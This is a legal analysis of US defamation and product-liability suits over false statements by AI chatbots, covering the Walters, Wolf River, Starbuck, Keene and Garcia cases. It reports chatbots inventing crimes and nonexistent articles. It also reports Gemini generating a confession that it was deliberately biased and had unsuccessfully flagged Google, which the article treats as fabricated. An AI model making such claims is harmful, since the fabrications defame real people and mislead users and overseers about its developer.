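American law recognizes several kinds of damages for defamation. Actual damages compensate for harm the plaintiff can prove, including lost business, humiliation, distress and a worse standing in the community. Presumed damages let a jury award money without such proof for grave accusations, which can include cheating customers. The law allows this because reputational harm is hard to trace, since people who decide not to deal with someone seldom explain why. Punitive damages punish the defendant.

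Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court has required even private people to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages when the statement concerns a public matter. States can add their own limits. Tennessee, whose law Google wants applied in *Starbuck*, does not presume damages at all, but Adams held that Starbuck could rely on emotional distress. Starbuck alleges that he fears an attack on himself or his family by someone who believes the accusations.

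Walters could not recover any of these kinds of damages. He conceded that he was unharmed, and he had told friends that the case was bringing him "massive" publicity. Cason held that this concession made presumed damages irrelevant, and that Walters would have had to prove actual malice anyway because the statement concerned a public matter. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

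Walters's concession defeated his claim, but he would have had trouble without it. A reputation consists of what other people think, and the only known reader thought the same of Walters after the exchange as before. Someone in his position might still recover damages for distress in some states, or win a token sum as vindication. Neither would come close to paying for a suit against OpenAI, which had at least six lawyers from three firms on the case.

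Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, has evidence that readers believed the false statement. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that its sales staff noticed canceled contracts late in 2024 and that former customers said they had backed out after Google searches. The customers had read in the results that Wolf River had settled a suit by the attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such suit existed.

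In March 2025, a customer with a $150,000 contract asked about the supposed lawsuit, according to the complaint as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River's chief executive said the statements were false, but the customer canceled anyway. If the account is accurate, the customer acted on the accusation despite a much more specific warning than any disclaimer. This supports Volokh's point about rumors, because a reader who is merely unsure can still take their business elsewhere.

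The amount of damages is harder to establish. In a letter sent to Google with the complaint, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it raised its estimate of total damages to between $110 million and $210 million. The four canceled contracts that Browning describes account for only about 1.5% of the $24.7 million. To recover the rest, Wolf River would have to show that many more customers left, or never called, because of what they read on Google. It might compare its sales before and after the statements appeared, but Google could attribute any drop to the market or to the real lawsuits against other solar companies.

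The letter also claimed presumed damages. Volokh thinks Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it should only have to prove negligence to recover its actual losses. But a suit by an attorney general over the treatment of homeowners is very likely a public matter, in which case Wolf River would have to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages. The company would then depend heavily on customers willing to testify.

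No court has yet ruled on any of this, because the parties spent months arguing over which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026, because Google had learned from the letter in March 2025 how much money was at stake and then missed the 30-day deadline for moving the case. No decision on the merits appears to have been reported since.

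Most people whom a chatbot falsely accuses won't have customers who explain why they left. John Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar whose comments Volokh reprinted in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, expects a private person to struggle in court if they know that a chatbot produces a false accusation but not which friends or co-workers have seen it. He thinks a prominent warning would not defeat the claim outright, but could make judges and juries doubt that the accusation caused any loss. His example of a strong claim is a job applicant who can prove that an employer turned them down because of a fabrication, but employers rarely tell rejected applicants what they looked up.

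## What the company must have known or neglected

In the United States, a plaintiff who shows that a chatbot published a false and damaging statement, and that readers would have believed it, must still prove that the company was at fault. Under Supreme Court decisions about newspapers and magazines, the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. Those decisions rest on the assumption that an editor could have read the statement before publication. Nobody at Google or OpenAI reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so plaintiffs have to look for fault elsewhere in the company.

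### Public and private plaintiffs

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) began with a newspaper advertisement that misstated several facts about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. A city commissioner sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that public officials cannot recover damages for a falsehood about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice. It later extended the rule to public figures.

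For actual malice, a defendant is reckless only if it "entertained serious doubts" about the statement (Dallas Bar Association, 2026). This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of recklessness, and spite is irrelevant. A public figure therefore cannot win a defamation claim against a publisher who carelessly believed a false story. The plaintiff also needs clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual "more likely than not" but less than a criminal conviction requires.

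*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) allowed a lower standard of fault for private plaintiffs. The magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court let each state choose its own standard as long as it required some fault, and most states chose negligence.

Most plaintiffs who have obtained rulings against AI companies so far are public figures, who have more to prove. Google and Robby Starbuck agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that he is a public figure. James Keene is a limited public figure, one who is prominent on a particular subject, according to Bot Mutiny. Mark Walters's radio program drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment, according to the ruling quoted on Eric Goldman's blog.

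Public figures face a heavier burden in defamation cases partly because they can respond publicly to false claims. The judge in *Walters* relied on this reason, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. It is less convincing when the claim comes from a chatbot. Walters could deny a newspaper story publicly and reach much of its audience, but he would have no way to find the people who had received a chatbot's answer in private.

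### Whose knowledge counts

On August 14, 2025, Google's Gemma model generated a statement that it had fabricated sexual-abuse accusations against Starbuck and that no credible allegations existed. The same answer included a claim that the invented women were really complaining about workplace mistreatment. If a person had written that answer, a jury could easily find that the writer knew the accusations were false.

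Eugene Volokh, commenting on the suit in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), wrote that actual malice means knowledge or recklessness on the part of Google the company, not the AI. Under a 2022 Delaware Supreme Court decision that Adams applied, a plaintiff suing an institution must also show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

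In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper ran an advertisement that contained errors, although its own files held accurate articles about the same events. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors, because nobody had shown that the people responsible for the advertisement knew. The same reasoning probably applies to training data. If a model invents a conviction for someone whose correct biography is in its training text, the company had the correct information, but no employee compared it with the answer.

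Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* presents a defense argument that hallucinations cannot meet the test for knowledge or reckless disregard because they do not result from human choice. That is right about the individual sentence, which no human chose. But people at the company decided to release the product and decide how to handle complaints about it, and a plaintiff can ask what they knew when they made those decisions.

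### Known error rates, careless design and ignored complaints

Walters used the simplest theory of fault, that the company knew its model made things up and offered it to the public anyway. Such knowledge is easy to prove, since every major developer admits it. But knowing that a model makes some errors doesn't establish that the company knew a particular statement was probably false. An engineer who knows that 9 answers in 100 are wrong has reason to think that any given answer is probably right. The judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output about Walters would probably be false. She had earlier denied a motion to dismiss his suit, but that ruling lends the theory little support because her order gave no detailed explanation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes.

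A company's knowledge that its model makes errors could hurt its defense more if that knowledge were specific. Suppose internal tests showed that the model got most questions about the criminal records of little-known people wrong. Managers would then have reason to doubt any criminal accusation the model made about such a person, and a decision to let it keep answering those questions would look much more like recklessness. A plaintiff would need the test results to make this argument, and would have to get past a motion to dismiss before seeing them.

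A second approach is to show that the company designed or tested the model carelessly. This suits private plaintiffs, who need to prove only negligence. They have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the statement. That normally takes an expert and internal documents, and Haynes Boone notes that Walters produced neither. Evidence of careless design or testing can also support a product-liability claim, which has different rules.

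Comparisons with rival products might help show negligence. When a woman asked Starbuck about accusations she had heard, he showed her on his phone that other AI platforms did not produce them. But the same question can get a different answer each time, so one answer without the accusations proves little. Starbuck had also accused Meta's AI of defaming him, which makes it harder to argue that Google fell below the industry's ordinary standard.

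A public figure cannot win by proving carelessness alone, however extreme, but proof of deliberate ignorance can be enough. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had neither listened to a tape nor interviewed a witness who could have shown whether its accusation was true. An AI company that decided not to test for false accusations because it feared what it would find could face a similar argument, though the plaintiff would need evidence of that motive.

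A public figure's most promising theory is that the company ignored a complaint. This theory works better against a chatbot than against a newspaper because courts judge actual malice at the time of publication. A complaint about a printed article usually arrives too late to prove what the editors knew when they printed it. But a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so if the subject complains on Monday and another user receives the same accusation on Friday, the company had the complaint before Friday's publication.

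The plaintiff still has to prove that the complaint identified the falsehood and reached someone responsible for the output, that the company failed to act when it could have, and that someone other than the plaintiff received the accusation afterward. Starbuck and Keene both rely on this theory, but they have different parts of the proof.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta first, filing in Delaware Superior Court in April 2025 over false statements generated by Meta AI. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) described it as a fairly familiar defamation case, except that no human had written the words. The parties settled in August, and Starbuck then advised Meta about AI bias. The settlement left no ruling on fault, and it is little guide to what an ordinary person could obtain,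 since few people have Starbuck's audience or advice that Meta would want.

He sued Google in the same court in October 2025. He says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was connecting him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and that Bard also produced arguments for executing him. By his account, he posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. He says he then emailed her the details.

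In February 2024 Starbuck posted again and tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director working on Bard, who then followed him on X. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Google's legal department received the letters that Starbuck's lawyers sent on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

The suit concerns 22 outputs from the weeks that followed, the first five dated August 14. Nine include accusations of sexual misconduct, and four describe him as involved in the January 6 Capitol riot. The last, from October 17, describes him shooting a man in the leg and pleading guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not claim that any of this is true.

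Starbuck is suing Google only over outputs from 2025, and he uses the earlier episode with its older chatbot, Bard, as evidence of what the company knew. Claims Journal (2026), however, reported the July 2026 ruling as though Bard's statements were the ones at issue. A Google spokesperson said that most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, and that a creative enough user can make any chatbot say something misleading, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. This reply could hurt Google because it implies that the company knew about the problem by 2023, but it could also help by suggesting that Google tried to fix the problem rather than ignoring it.

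Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on July 24, 2026, but stressed that she was not endorsing any of Starbuck's allegations. In Delaware, a complaint survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff could conceivably win. She applied that standard to the lawyers' letters, saying, "The guidepost here is possibility." Federal courts are stricter and require a complaint to be plausible, which is somewhere between possible and probable. The Hoover Institution describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive.

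The low threshold affected every part of the ruling. It allowed Adams to count the AI's own figure of 2,843,917 recipients in favor of publication. She also found the claim of emotional distress sufficient for damages under both Delaware and Tennessee law, so she did not need to decide which state's law applied.

Google argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but Adams held that this standard applies to proof, after the parties have exchanged evidence. Delaware lets a plaintiff allege malice in general terms at the pleading stage. Adams relied mainly on the letters, the posts on X and the AI's supposed confession of bias, and added that inventing sources can also support a finding of malice.

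The letters are potentially the best evidence, but neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which statements they identified. She said they would help Starbuck if they listed the same 22 accusations and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and those people could have acted but did nothing. Both letters are older than all 22 outputs, so they could have identified those accusations only if Google's AI had already made them earlier in the summer. If the letters complained about something else, they would show that Google knew its AI was unreliable about Starbuck, which is weaker than knowing that a particular accusation was false.

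Google also objected that the letters went to its lawyers and not to its engineers. Adams declined to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing outputs. She noted that little case law addresses how to show that the responsible people at a company had knowledge in an AI case, and that teams create and manage such tools. Starbuck will eventually have to name the responsible people and prove what they knew.

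The posts on X are much weaker evidence because they concerned a different model and a different falsehood. A Google employee could not have learned from a complaint about Richard Spencer that a later product would invent a rape accusation. Adams kept the posts in the case because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a design.

The invented sources are hard to fit into existing law. Google's AI supported its accusations with articles that do not exist, some attributed to real journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* and other outlets. When a human reporter invents a source, the invention proves that the reporter knew the story had no basis. No one at Google made up these articles, so they do not prove that the company knew the accusations had no basis. At most, they show that anyone who checked could easily have detected the falsehood.

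### Whether a chatbot's account of its own design is evidence

Starbuck's most dramatic evidence comes from Gemini's own responses. On September 9, 2025, after a user pressed it about the false statements, one response attributed them to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. A later response added that Google wanted to silence a critic of its censorship policies. If these explanations were true, Starbuck would have proof of deliberate falsehood, which is more than actual malice requires.

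Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the confession. Adams replied that assuming this would mean drawing an inference against the plaintiff. She found it possible that the AI had examined its own programming, discovered the bias there and reported it accurately. She called this theory "sensational," as does *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026). When Starbuck filed the suit, the Volokh Conspiracy had dismissed such "admissions" as red herrings, arguing that an AI's statements are not evidence of the facts or the law.

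Volokh is right because of how the systems work. A model generates an account of its own design the same way it generates a biography of Starbuck, by producing likely text. It does not normally have access to its developer's internal emails or to a record of why anyone made a design decision. Its descriptions of its own processing can be wrong even on trivial matters. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by tracing how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model had estimated the total and worked out the last digit along separate paths, but when they asked how it had done the sum, it produced an explanation of the standard school method of carrying the one.

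The best evidence against the confession is in the suit itself, because by Starbuck's own account, Google's AI had already made up a story about Google's conduct toward him. His *Complaint* reports that in 2023 Bard generated a statement that Google had acknowledged its errors and apologized to him, which he says Google never did.

The figure of 2,843,917 users has a similar problem. The complaint appears to take it from the September 9 conversation, but also uses it as the total on October 22, when Starbuck sued. A real count would presumably have risen in those six weeks, since he says the falsehoods continued. Gemini's output also included claims that it had flagged the problem to Google without success and was confessing to hold Google accountable. This reads like a whistleblower's statement, which a language model is likely to generate in a conversation about corporate wrongdoing.

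Starbuck has one piece of evidence about bias that doesn't depend on the AI's description of itself. He alleges that Bard wrote arguments for putting him to death but would not do the same for the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One pair of prompts is a very small test, but an expert could extend it by asking the same questions many times about comparable activists on the left and right. If the false accusations fell mostly on one side, that would be real evidence of a skewed model. It would not show that anyone at Google intended the skew, because training text can produce one without anyone planning it. To show intent, Starbuck would need internal messages, instructions given to the model or testimony from the people who built it.

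### *Keene v. Google*

Keene's suit involves fewer outputs but has better evidence that Google was on notice. It began with four AI Overviews, dated from May 24 to June 27, 2025. The first two said he had been sentenced to life, in one case for the three murders. The third said he had been convicted of drug trafficking, and the fourth said he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He complained on May 27, May 31 and after June 27. In its apologies, Google allegedly called the statements errors by its AI.

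Judge Thomas Durkin let the suit go forward on September 14, 2026, except for the claim about drug trafficking. (Keene's 1997 drug conviction is no longer on his record.) Google relied on *Walters*, but Durkin thought the situations were wholly distinct. The editor in *Walters* had chosen to use a chatbot and received several signs that its answer was false. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for facts. According to the ruling, as quoted in Reason, Google itself describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information." Durkin also rejected the argument that a link to an accurate Wikipedia page cures a false summary. Many users would have no reason to open the page, and a citation makes the summary look more trustworthy.

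The apologies could be the most important fact in the case. A company that receives a denial may not know whom to believe. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court held that even a vehement denial does not prove actual malice, because accused people so commonly deny the accusations. Keene's complaints were different because Google could check them against the Wikipedia page its own Overviews cited. If Google then acknowledged the errors, it can hardly claim that it still believed the statements.

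Family members, friends and acquaintances saw the first two Overviews, which appeared within days of Keene's first complaint. Anyone who read them before May 27 did so before Google had notice. The Butner Overview is more useful for showing fault, because Keene had already complained twice when it appeared.

On October 14, 2026, Keene filed an amended complaint, which Bot Mutiny summarizes. Its central argument is that Google failed to correct the misinformation over seventeen months. It adds four statements from 2026:

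- June 15: he "is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina."
- July 8: he was a "successful drug/gun dealer."
- September 27: he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin."
- September 28: he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy."

Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. The new complaint claims at least $2.5 million on its first page but later asks for "$250.000.000," presumably meaning $250 million. The wording of the Butner statement matches the Overview from the previous June, so Google's records should help settle whether the statement really appeared in June 2026. If the date is right, Google repeated an accusation almost a year after apologizing for it, and Keene has about as good a case on notice as a public figure could expect. He would still have to show that the apologies came from, or reached, people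 responsible for AI Overviews. An apology from a customer-support employee who never told the engineers would prove much less.

### When the accusation returns in new words

A newspaper that learns of an error can delete or correct the sentence, but an AI company that receives a complaint has no stored sentence to delete. The model's next answer may contain the same accusation in different words, or a new one. Courts will then have to decide what the complaint gave the company notice of.

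Suppose a dentist tells a chatbot's developer that it falsely reported her conviction for insurance fraud. A month later, the chatbot tells a user that a jury found her guilty of cheating insurers. The wording is new, but the company knows the accusation is false, and a court should readily treat her complaint as notice. If the chatbot instead says that she settled a lawsuit over false billing, the company may have good reason to be suspicious, but her complaint didn't cover any lawsuit. If it says that she lost her license for operating on a patient while drunk, the company knows only that its model has been wrong about her before.

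A public figure needs proof that the company knew of or seriously doubted the particular statement, so the case gets weaker with each of these steps. Keene's new allegations weaken in a similar way. His complaints about a life sentence clearly cover the Butner statement. They don't cover gun dealing, and "kingpin" exaggerates a drug conspiracy he did plead guilty to.

Gemma's answers about Starbuck changed even faster. On August 14 it gave two names for his supposed accusers in one answer and a third name in another. A week later the accuser was a woman from a youth group, and on August 26 it was a woman he had supposedly met after a concert in Nashville. A filter that blocked each name after a complaint would not have stopped the accusations, because the next answer used a new name. But a nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article turned up on several dates in August and again on October 1, in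 support of accusations that ranged from domestic violence to misconduct in the pornography industry. A complaint about that article would have given Google something specific to look for.

One way around the problem is to treat notice as being about the person. On this view, after enough complaints the company knows that its model invents crimes for this person, and continuing to answer questions about their criminal history is reckless whatever the details. This fits how the systems fail better than a sentence-by-sentence approach, but it brings back the theory based on known error rates, applied to one person instead of everyone. The company would know that some future accusations were likely to be false without knowing which. A court would probably want to see how often the model had been wrong about the person, and ten false accusations in ten answers would be far more persuasive than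 ten in a thousand.

What the company did after the complaint also matters. If engineers blocked the accusation and tested a range of questions but missed an unusual wording, recklessness would be hard to prove because the company was trying to prevent the falsehood. If the company did nothing, it can't easily blame the difficulty of the problem. A company may also be unable to correct some copies of a model. Anyone can download Google's Gemma models, for example, so Google can change the versions it runs itself but not those already on other people's computers.

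Private people have to prove only that a reasonable company would have looked for variants after the first complaint and probably would have caught the new wording, not that anyone at the company doubted it. If the company ignored a dated complaint that quoted the output and pointed to a record disproving it, that would be strong evidence of negligence. But people can't complain about a fabrication until they know about it, and many learn of it only after somebody else has read it.

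## Whether a model that invents facts is a defective product

A plaintiff who can't prove what anyone at the company knew about a false statement may do better to challenge the chatbot's design. Under product-liability law, manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective goods. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that an employee doubted a particular sentence, or that anybody complained beforehand.

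Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, proposed applying product liability to chatbot fabrications in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). Defamation law's fault rules assume a speaker with a state of mind, and a chatbot has none that a court could examine. A product claim would depend on whether the company could reasonably have built a safer chatbot. No American court appears to have made an AI company pay the subject of a fabrication on this theory. Judges developed it for products like cars and power tools, so courts would have to adapt it to cover accusations.

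### Kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American case law, divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one soda bottle. The manufacturer is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, so every unit has it.
- A warning defect is the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

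A fabrication is closest to a design defect, because a model that invents a conviction is producing likely text, as its developer built it to do. A plaintiff could argue instead that the product is the individual answer, and that a false one has a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle. This argument would be attractive because the plaintiff wouldn't have to propose a safer design. But a cracked bottle can be compared with the bottler's specification, and a developer has no specification for what its model should say about a particular dentist. Courts that have treated software as a product have also looked at the whole app rather than single outputs.

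Failure-to-warn claims are also weak, because nearly every chatbot already carries a warning. The warning helps the user, who can check the answer, but not the person the answer describes, who may not know the conversation took place. In product-liability terms, that person is a bystander, like a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes. Bystanders can generally sue, and Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) to them in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976).

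A warning doesn't always excuse a bad design. According to the Restatement's commentary, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk in place. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a prominent label and mounted a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the company could have used a safer design for the bead, the part that holds a tire to its rim. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes works only if users act on it, and companies know that many users don't act on it.

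### Two tests for a design

Under the older consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), though many other states have moved away from it. In a chatbot case, the test would revive the argument over disclaimers in *Walters*, since the company would answer that ordinary users expect some errors. A plaintiff might do better against Google's AI Overviews, because Google promotes its search engine as a source of reliable information. It is also unclear whose expectations count when the person harmed never used the product.

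The newer test, in section 2(b) of the Restatement, compares risk with utility. The plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and show that not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Judges and juries consider how likely and serious the harm was, what the alternative would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

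The risk-utility test is close to ordinary negligence, even though lawyers often call all product liability strict, because it depends on whether a precaution was worth taking. The test requires a specific precaution, which would have been a problem for Mark Walters. He argued more broadly that releasing an error-prone model was negligent in itself, and the Georgia court rejected that argument.

### A worked example

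In a 2023 law-review article on libel by language models, Eugene Volokh argued that a company could be liable for negligent design if it left out a reasonable safeguard, such as software that checks whether a quotation attributed to a newspaper exists. A similar safeguard would check whether a cited article exists and, if it can't be found, withhold any accusation based on it.

All the figures below are invented. They describe one month of a large chatbot's answers that accuse a named person of wrongdoing and cite an article.

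| Accusations citing an article | Number per month (invented) |
|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 |
| True | 96,000 |
| False, and the article does not exist | 2,500 |
| False, and the article exists but does not support the accusation | 1,500 |

1. **Errors avoided.** Suppose the check catches 90% of the nonexistent articles. It then stops 2,250 false accusations. Most false accusations do no measurable damage, but suppose 1 in 100 costs its subject an average of $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per accusation, so the check prevents about $450,000 of harm a month.
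2. **Cost of running it.** At one cent per search, 100,000 searches cost $1,000. Engineers to maintain the system cost another $100,000.
3. **True answers lost.** Some real articles are behind paywalls, have been deleted or carry a slightly different title. If the check wrongly withholds 2% of the true accusations, users lose 1,920 of them. Some of those would have been valuable, for example by steering a homeowner away from a dishonest contractor. At $50 each, the loss is $96,000.
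4. **Comparison.** The check costs $197,000 in all and prevents $450,000 of harm, so a jury could reasonably find that the company should have adopted it.

The result depends heavily on the third step. If the check wrongly withheld 10% of the true accusations, users would lose 9,600 of them, worth $480,000, and the check would do more harm than good. It breaks even at a little over 7%. A company could also reduce this loss by showing the accusation with a note that it couldn't find the source, but more of the risk would remain.

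A plaintiff also has to show that the check would have stopped the statement that did the damage. Robby Starbuck could probably show this for the accusations that cited a nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article, as could Jonathan Turley for the accusation falsely attributed to *The Washington Post*. James Keene and Wolf River Electric could not, because the Overviews about them linked to real pages. They would need a different check, one that compares each accusation with the page it cites, which is harder to build and would make more mistakes.

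Under the Restatement, courts judge a design as of the date of sale. The version of ChatGPT that wrote about Walters in 2023 had no internet connection, so OpenAI would have had to add a search tool before the model could check anything. Google could hardly make that argument about its products in 2025, since it already ran a search engine.

### Whether information can be a product

The worked example assumes that product-liability law applies. The main case against that assumption is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. The judges worried that strict liability for mistakes would make authors and publishers afraid to share ideas. They also held that the publisher had no duty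 to check the book's accuracy.

Aeronautical charts are the best-known exception. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. Its chart showed two views of the airport approach at very different scales without making this clear graphically, and the appeals court that later decided *Winter* treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held the chart's publisher liable even though the flawed landing procedure came from the government. The *Winter* judges explained these cases by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product when it fails to yield the result it was designed for.

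A chatbot resembles both the chart and the mushroom book in some ways. A person who asks it whether a contractor has a criminal record is using it much as a pilot uses a chart, to get a fact quickly and act on it. But the chatbot also writes essays and opinions, and its answers are prose that users read for meaning, like the mushroom book. The chart comparison is strongest for a narrow tool, such as one that produces background reports on job applicants, and rather weak for a general chatbot.

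The concern that liability would silence authors is also less convincing when a company generates text automatically, because requiring a developer to check citations would not lead an author to abandon a book. Users could still lose true information, though, as in the third step of the example.

### What *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided

The leading ruling on chatbots as products came from a wrongful-death suit. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional people. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after talking to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI argued, among other things, that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability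 Law*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. But she relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

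Conway made the same distinction. Garcia complained about what the characters said, including sexual remarks and comments about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects of the second kind rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app."

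The distinction is difficult to apply because conversations were what hurt Setzer. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The subject of a false accusation could likewise argue that it reached users only because the developer left out a source check. Like an age check, a source check is a working part of the software and doesn't favor any opinion. But a source check is meant to change what the answer says, while an age check limits who can use the app. A judge applying Conway's distinction could easily classify a false accusation as one of the "expressions."

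Two other parts of the ruling could matter to subjects. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Walters lost on a theory that sounds similar, but Garcia had not yet had to prove that anybody breached the duty, which negligence also requires. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped build it into the app. On that reasoning, a developer that supplies a defective model for another company's product could be liable along with the deployer.

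The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. It came on a motion to dismiss, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. Courts have also split over similar claims against social media companies. As Conway noted, a California state court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over particular features of several platforms to proceed. Other families have brought similar claims over chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for defective design and failure to warn.

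### Whether the law of products covers reputation

Garcia's claim concerned a death, which product-liability law has always covered. A person whom a chatbot invents facts about usually loses reputation or income instead, and might not be able to recover for that even if a court treated the chatbot as a product. The Restatement covers harm to people and property, and it covers lost income only when that loss follows from a physical injury or damage to property. For example, a factory can recover lost profits if it closes for a week because a defective machine burned down part of the building. The rule would not cover a contractor who loses customers because of a false AI summary, since the only loss is profits.

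The limit exists partly because financial losses can spread without any obvious end, and partly because businesses can deal with them by contract. The second reason doesn't apply to subjects, who have no chance to negotiate a contract with the developer. The first is also weaker than usual here, since a false accusation names the person it will hurt. These are good arguments for changing the rule, but a trial judge may well leave that to an appeals court or a legislature.

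A plaintiff could avoid the Restatement's limit by suing for ordinary negligence, which is consistent with Volokh's argument. But courts often classify a claim by its substance rather than its label. If the harm comes from a false statement that damaged someone's reputation, a judge may treat the suit as defamation and require the plaintiff to prove every element of defamation.

### Whether strict liability for false statements is constitutional

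The Supreme Court has limited this kind of relabeling. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a public figure sued over a crude parody, and a jury rejected his libel claim but awarded damages for emotional distress. The Court reversed because a public figure could not avoid proving a false statement of fact and actual malice by bringing a different claim. A court would very likely apply the same reasoning to a product claim by Starbuck or Keene.

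Private people can recover more easily, because *Gertz* lets them sue for negligence. A claim that the developer unreasonably left out a source check is a negligence claim in substance, so it should satisfy *Gertz* if the plaintiff proves an actual loss. This is a major advantage of Volokh's version over true strict liability, which would make a company pay even for false accusations that got past a good check. *Gertz* seems to rule that out for matters of public concern.

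The law is less settled for private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The agency's 17-year-old employee had mistaken a bankruptcy filed by one of the contractor's former employees for the contractor's own. Language models make the same kind of error when they merge facts about different people. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report concerned a private matter, but it didn't clearly decide whether such a plaintiff has to prove any fault. A chatbot's answer to one user about one contractor's finances could be a similar case.

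The constitutional obstacle would mostly disappear if model output were not speech. Conway left that question open, partly because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But a defamation plaintiff would find it awkward to argue that they don't, because it is hard to claim both that an answer communicated nothing and that readers believed it as a statement of fact.

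### The new European directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product, but its new rules do little to protect people's reputations. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. Lawyers had disputed whether the old directive covered software, as heise online's *Software providers beware* explains. The new one expressly covers stand-alone software, including online services and AI systems, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

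The directive makes it easier to prove a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These provisions would be very useful to a subject who could rely on them, but most can't, because of the kinds of harm the directive covers:

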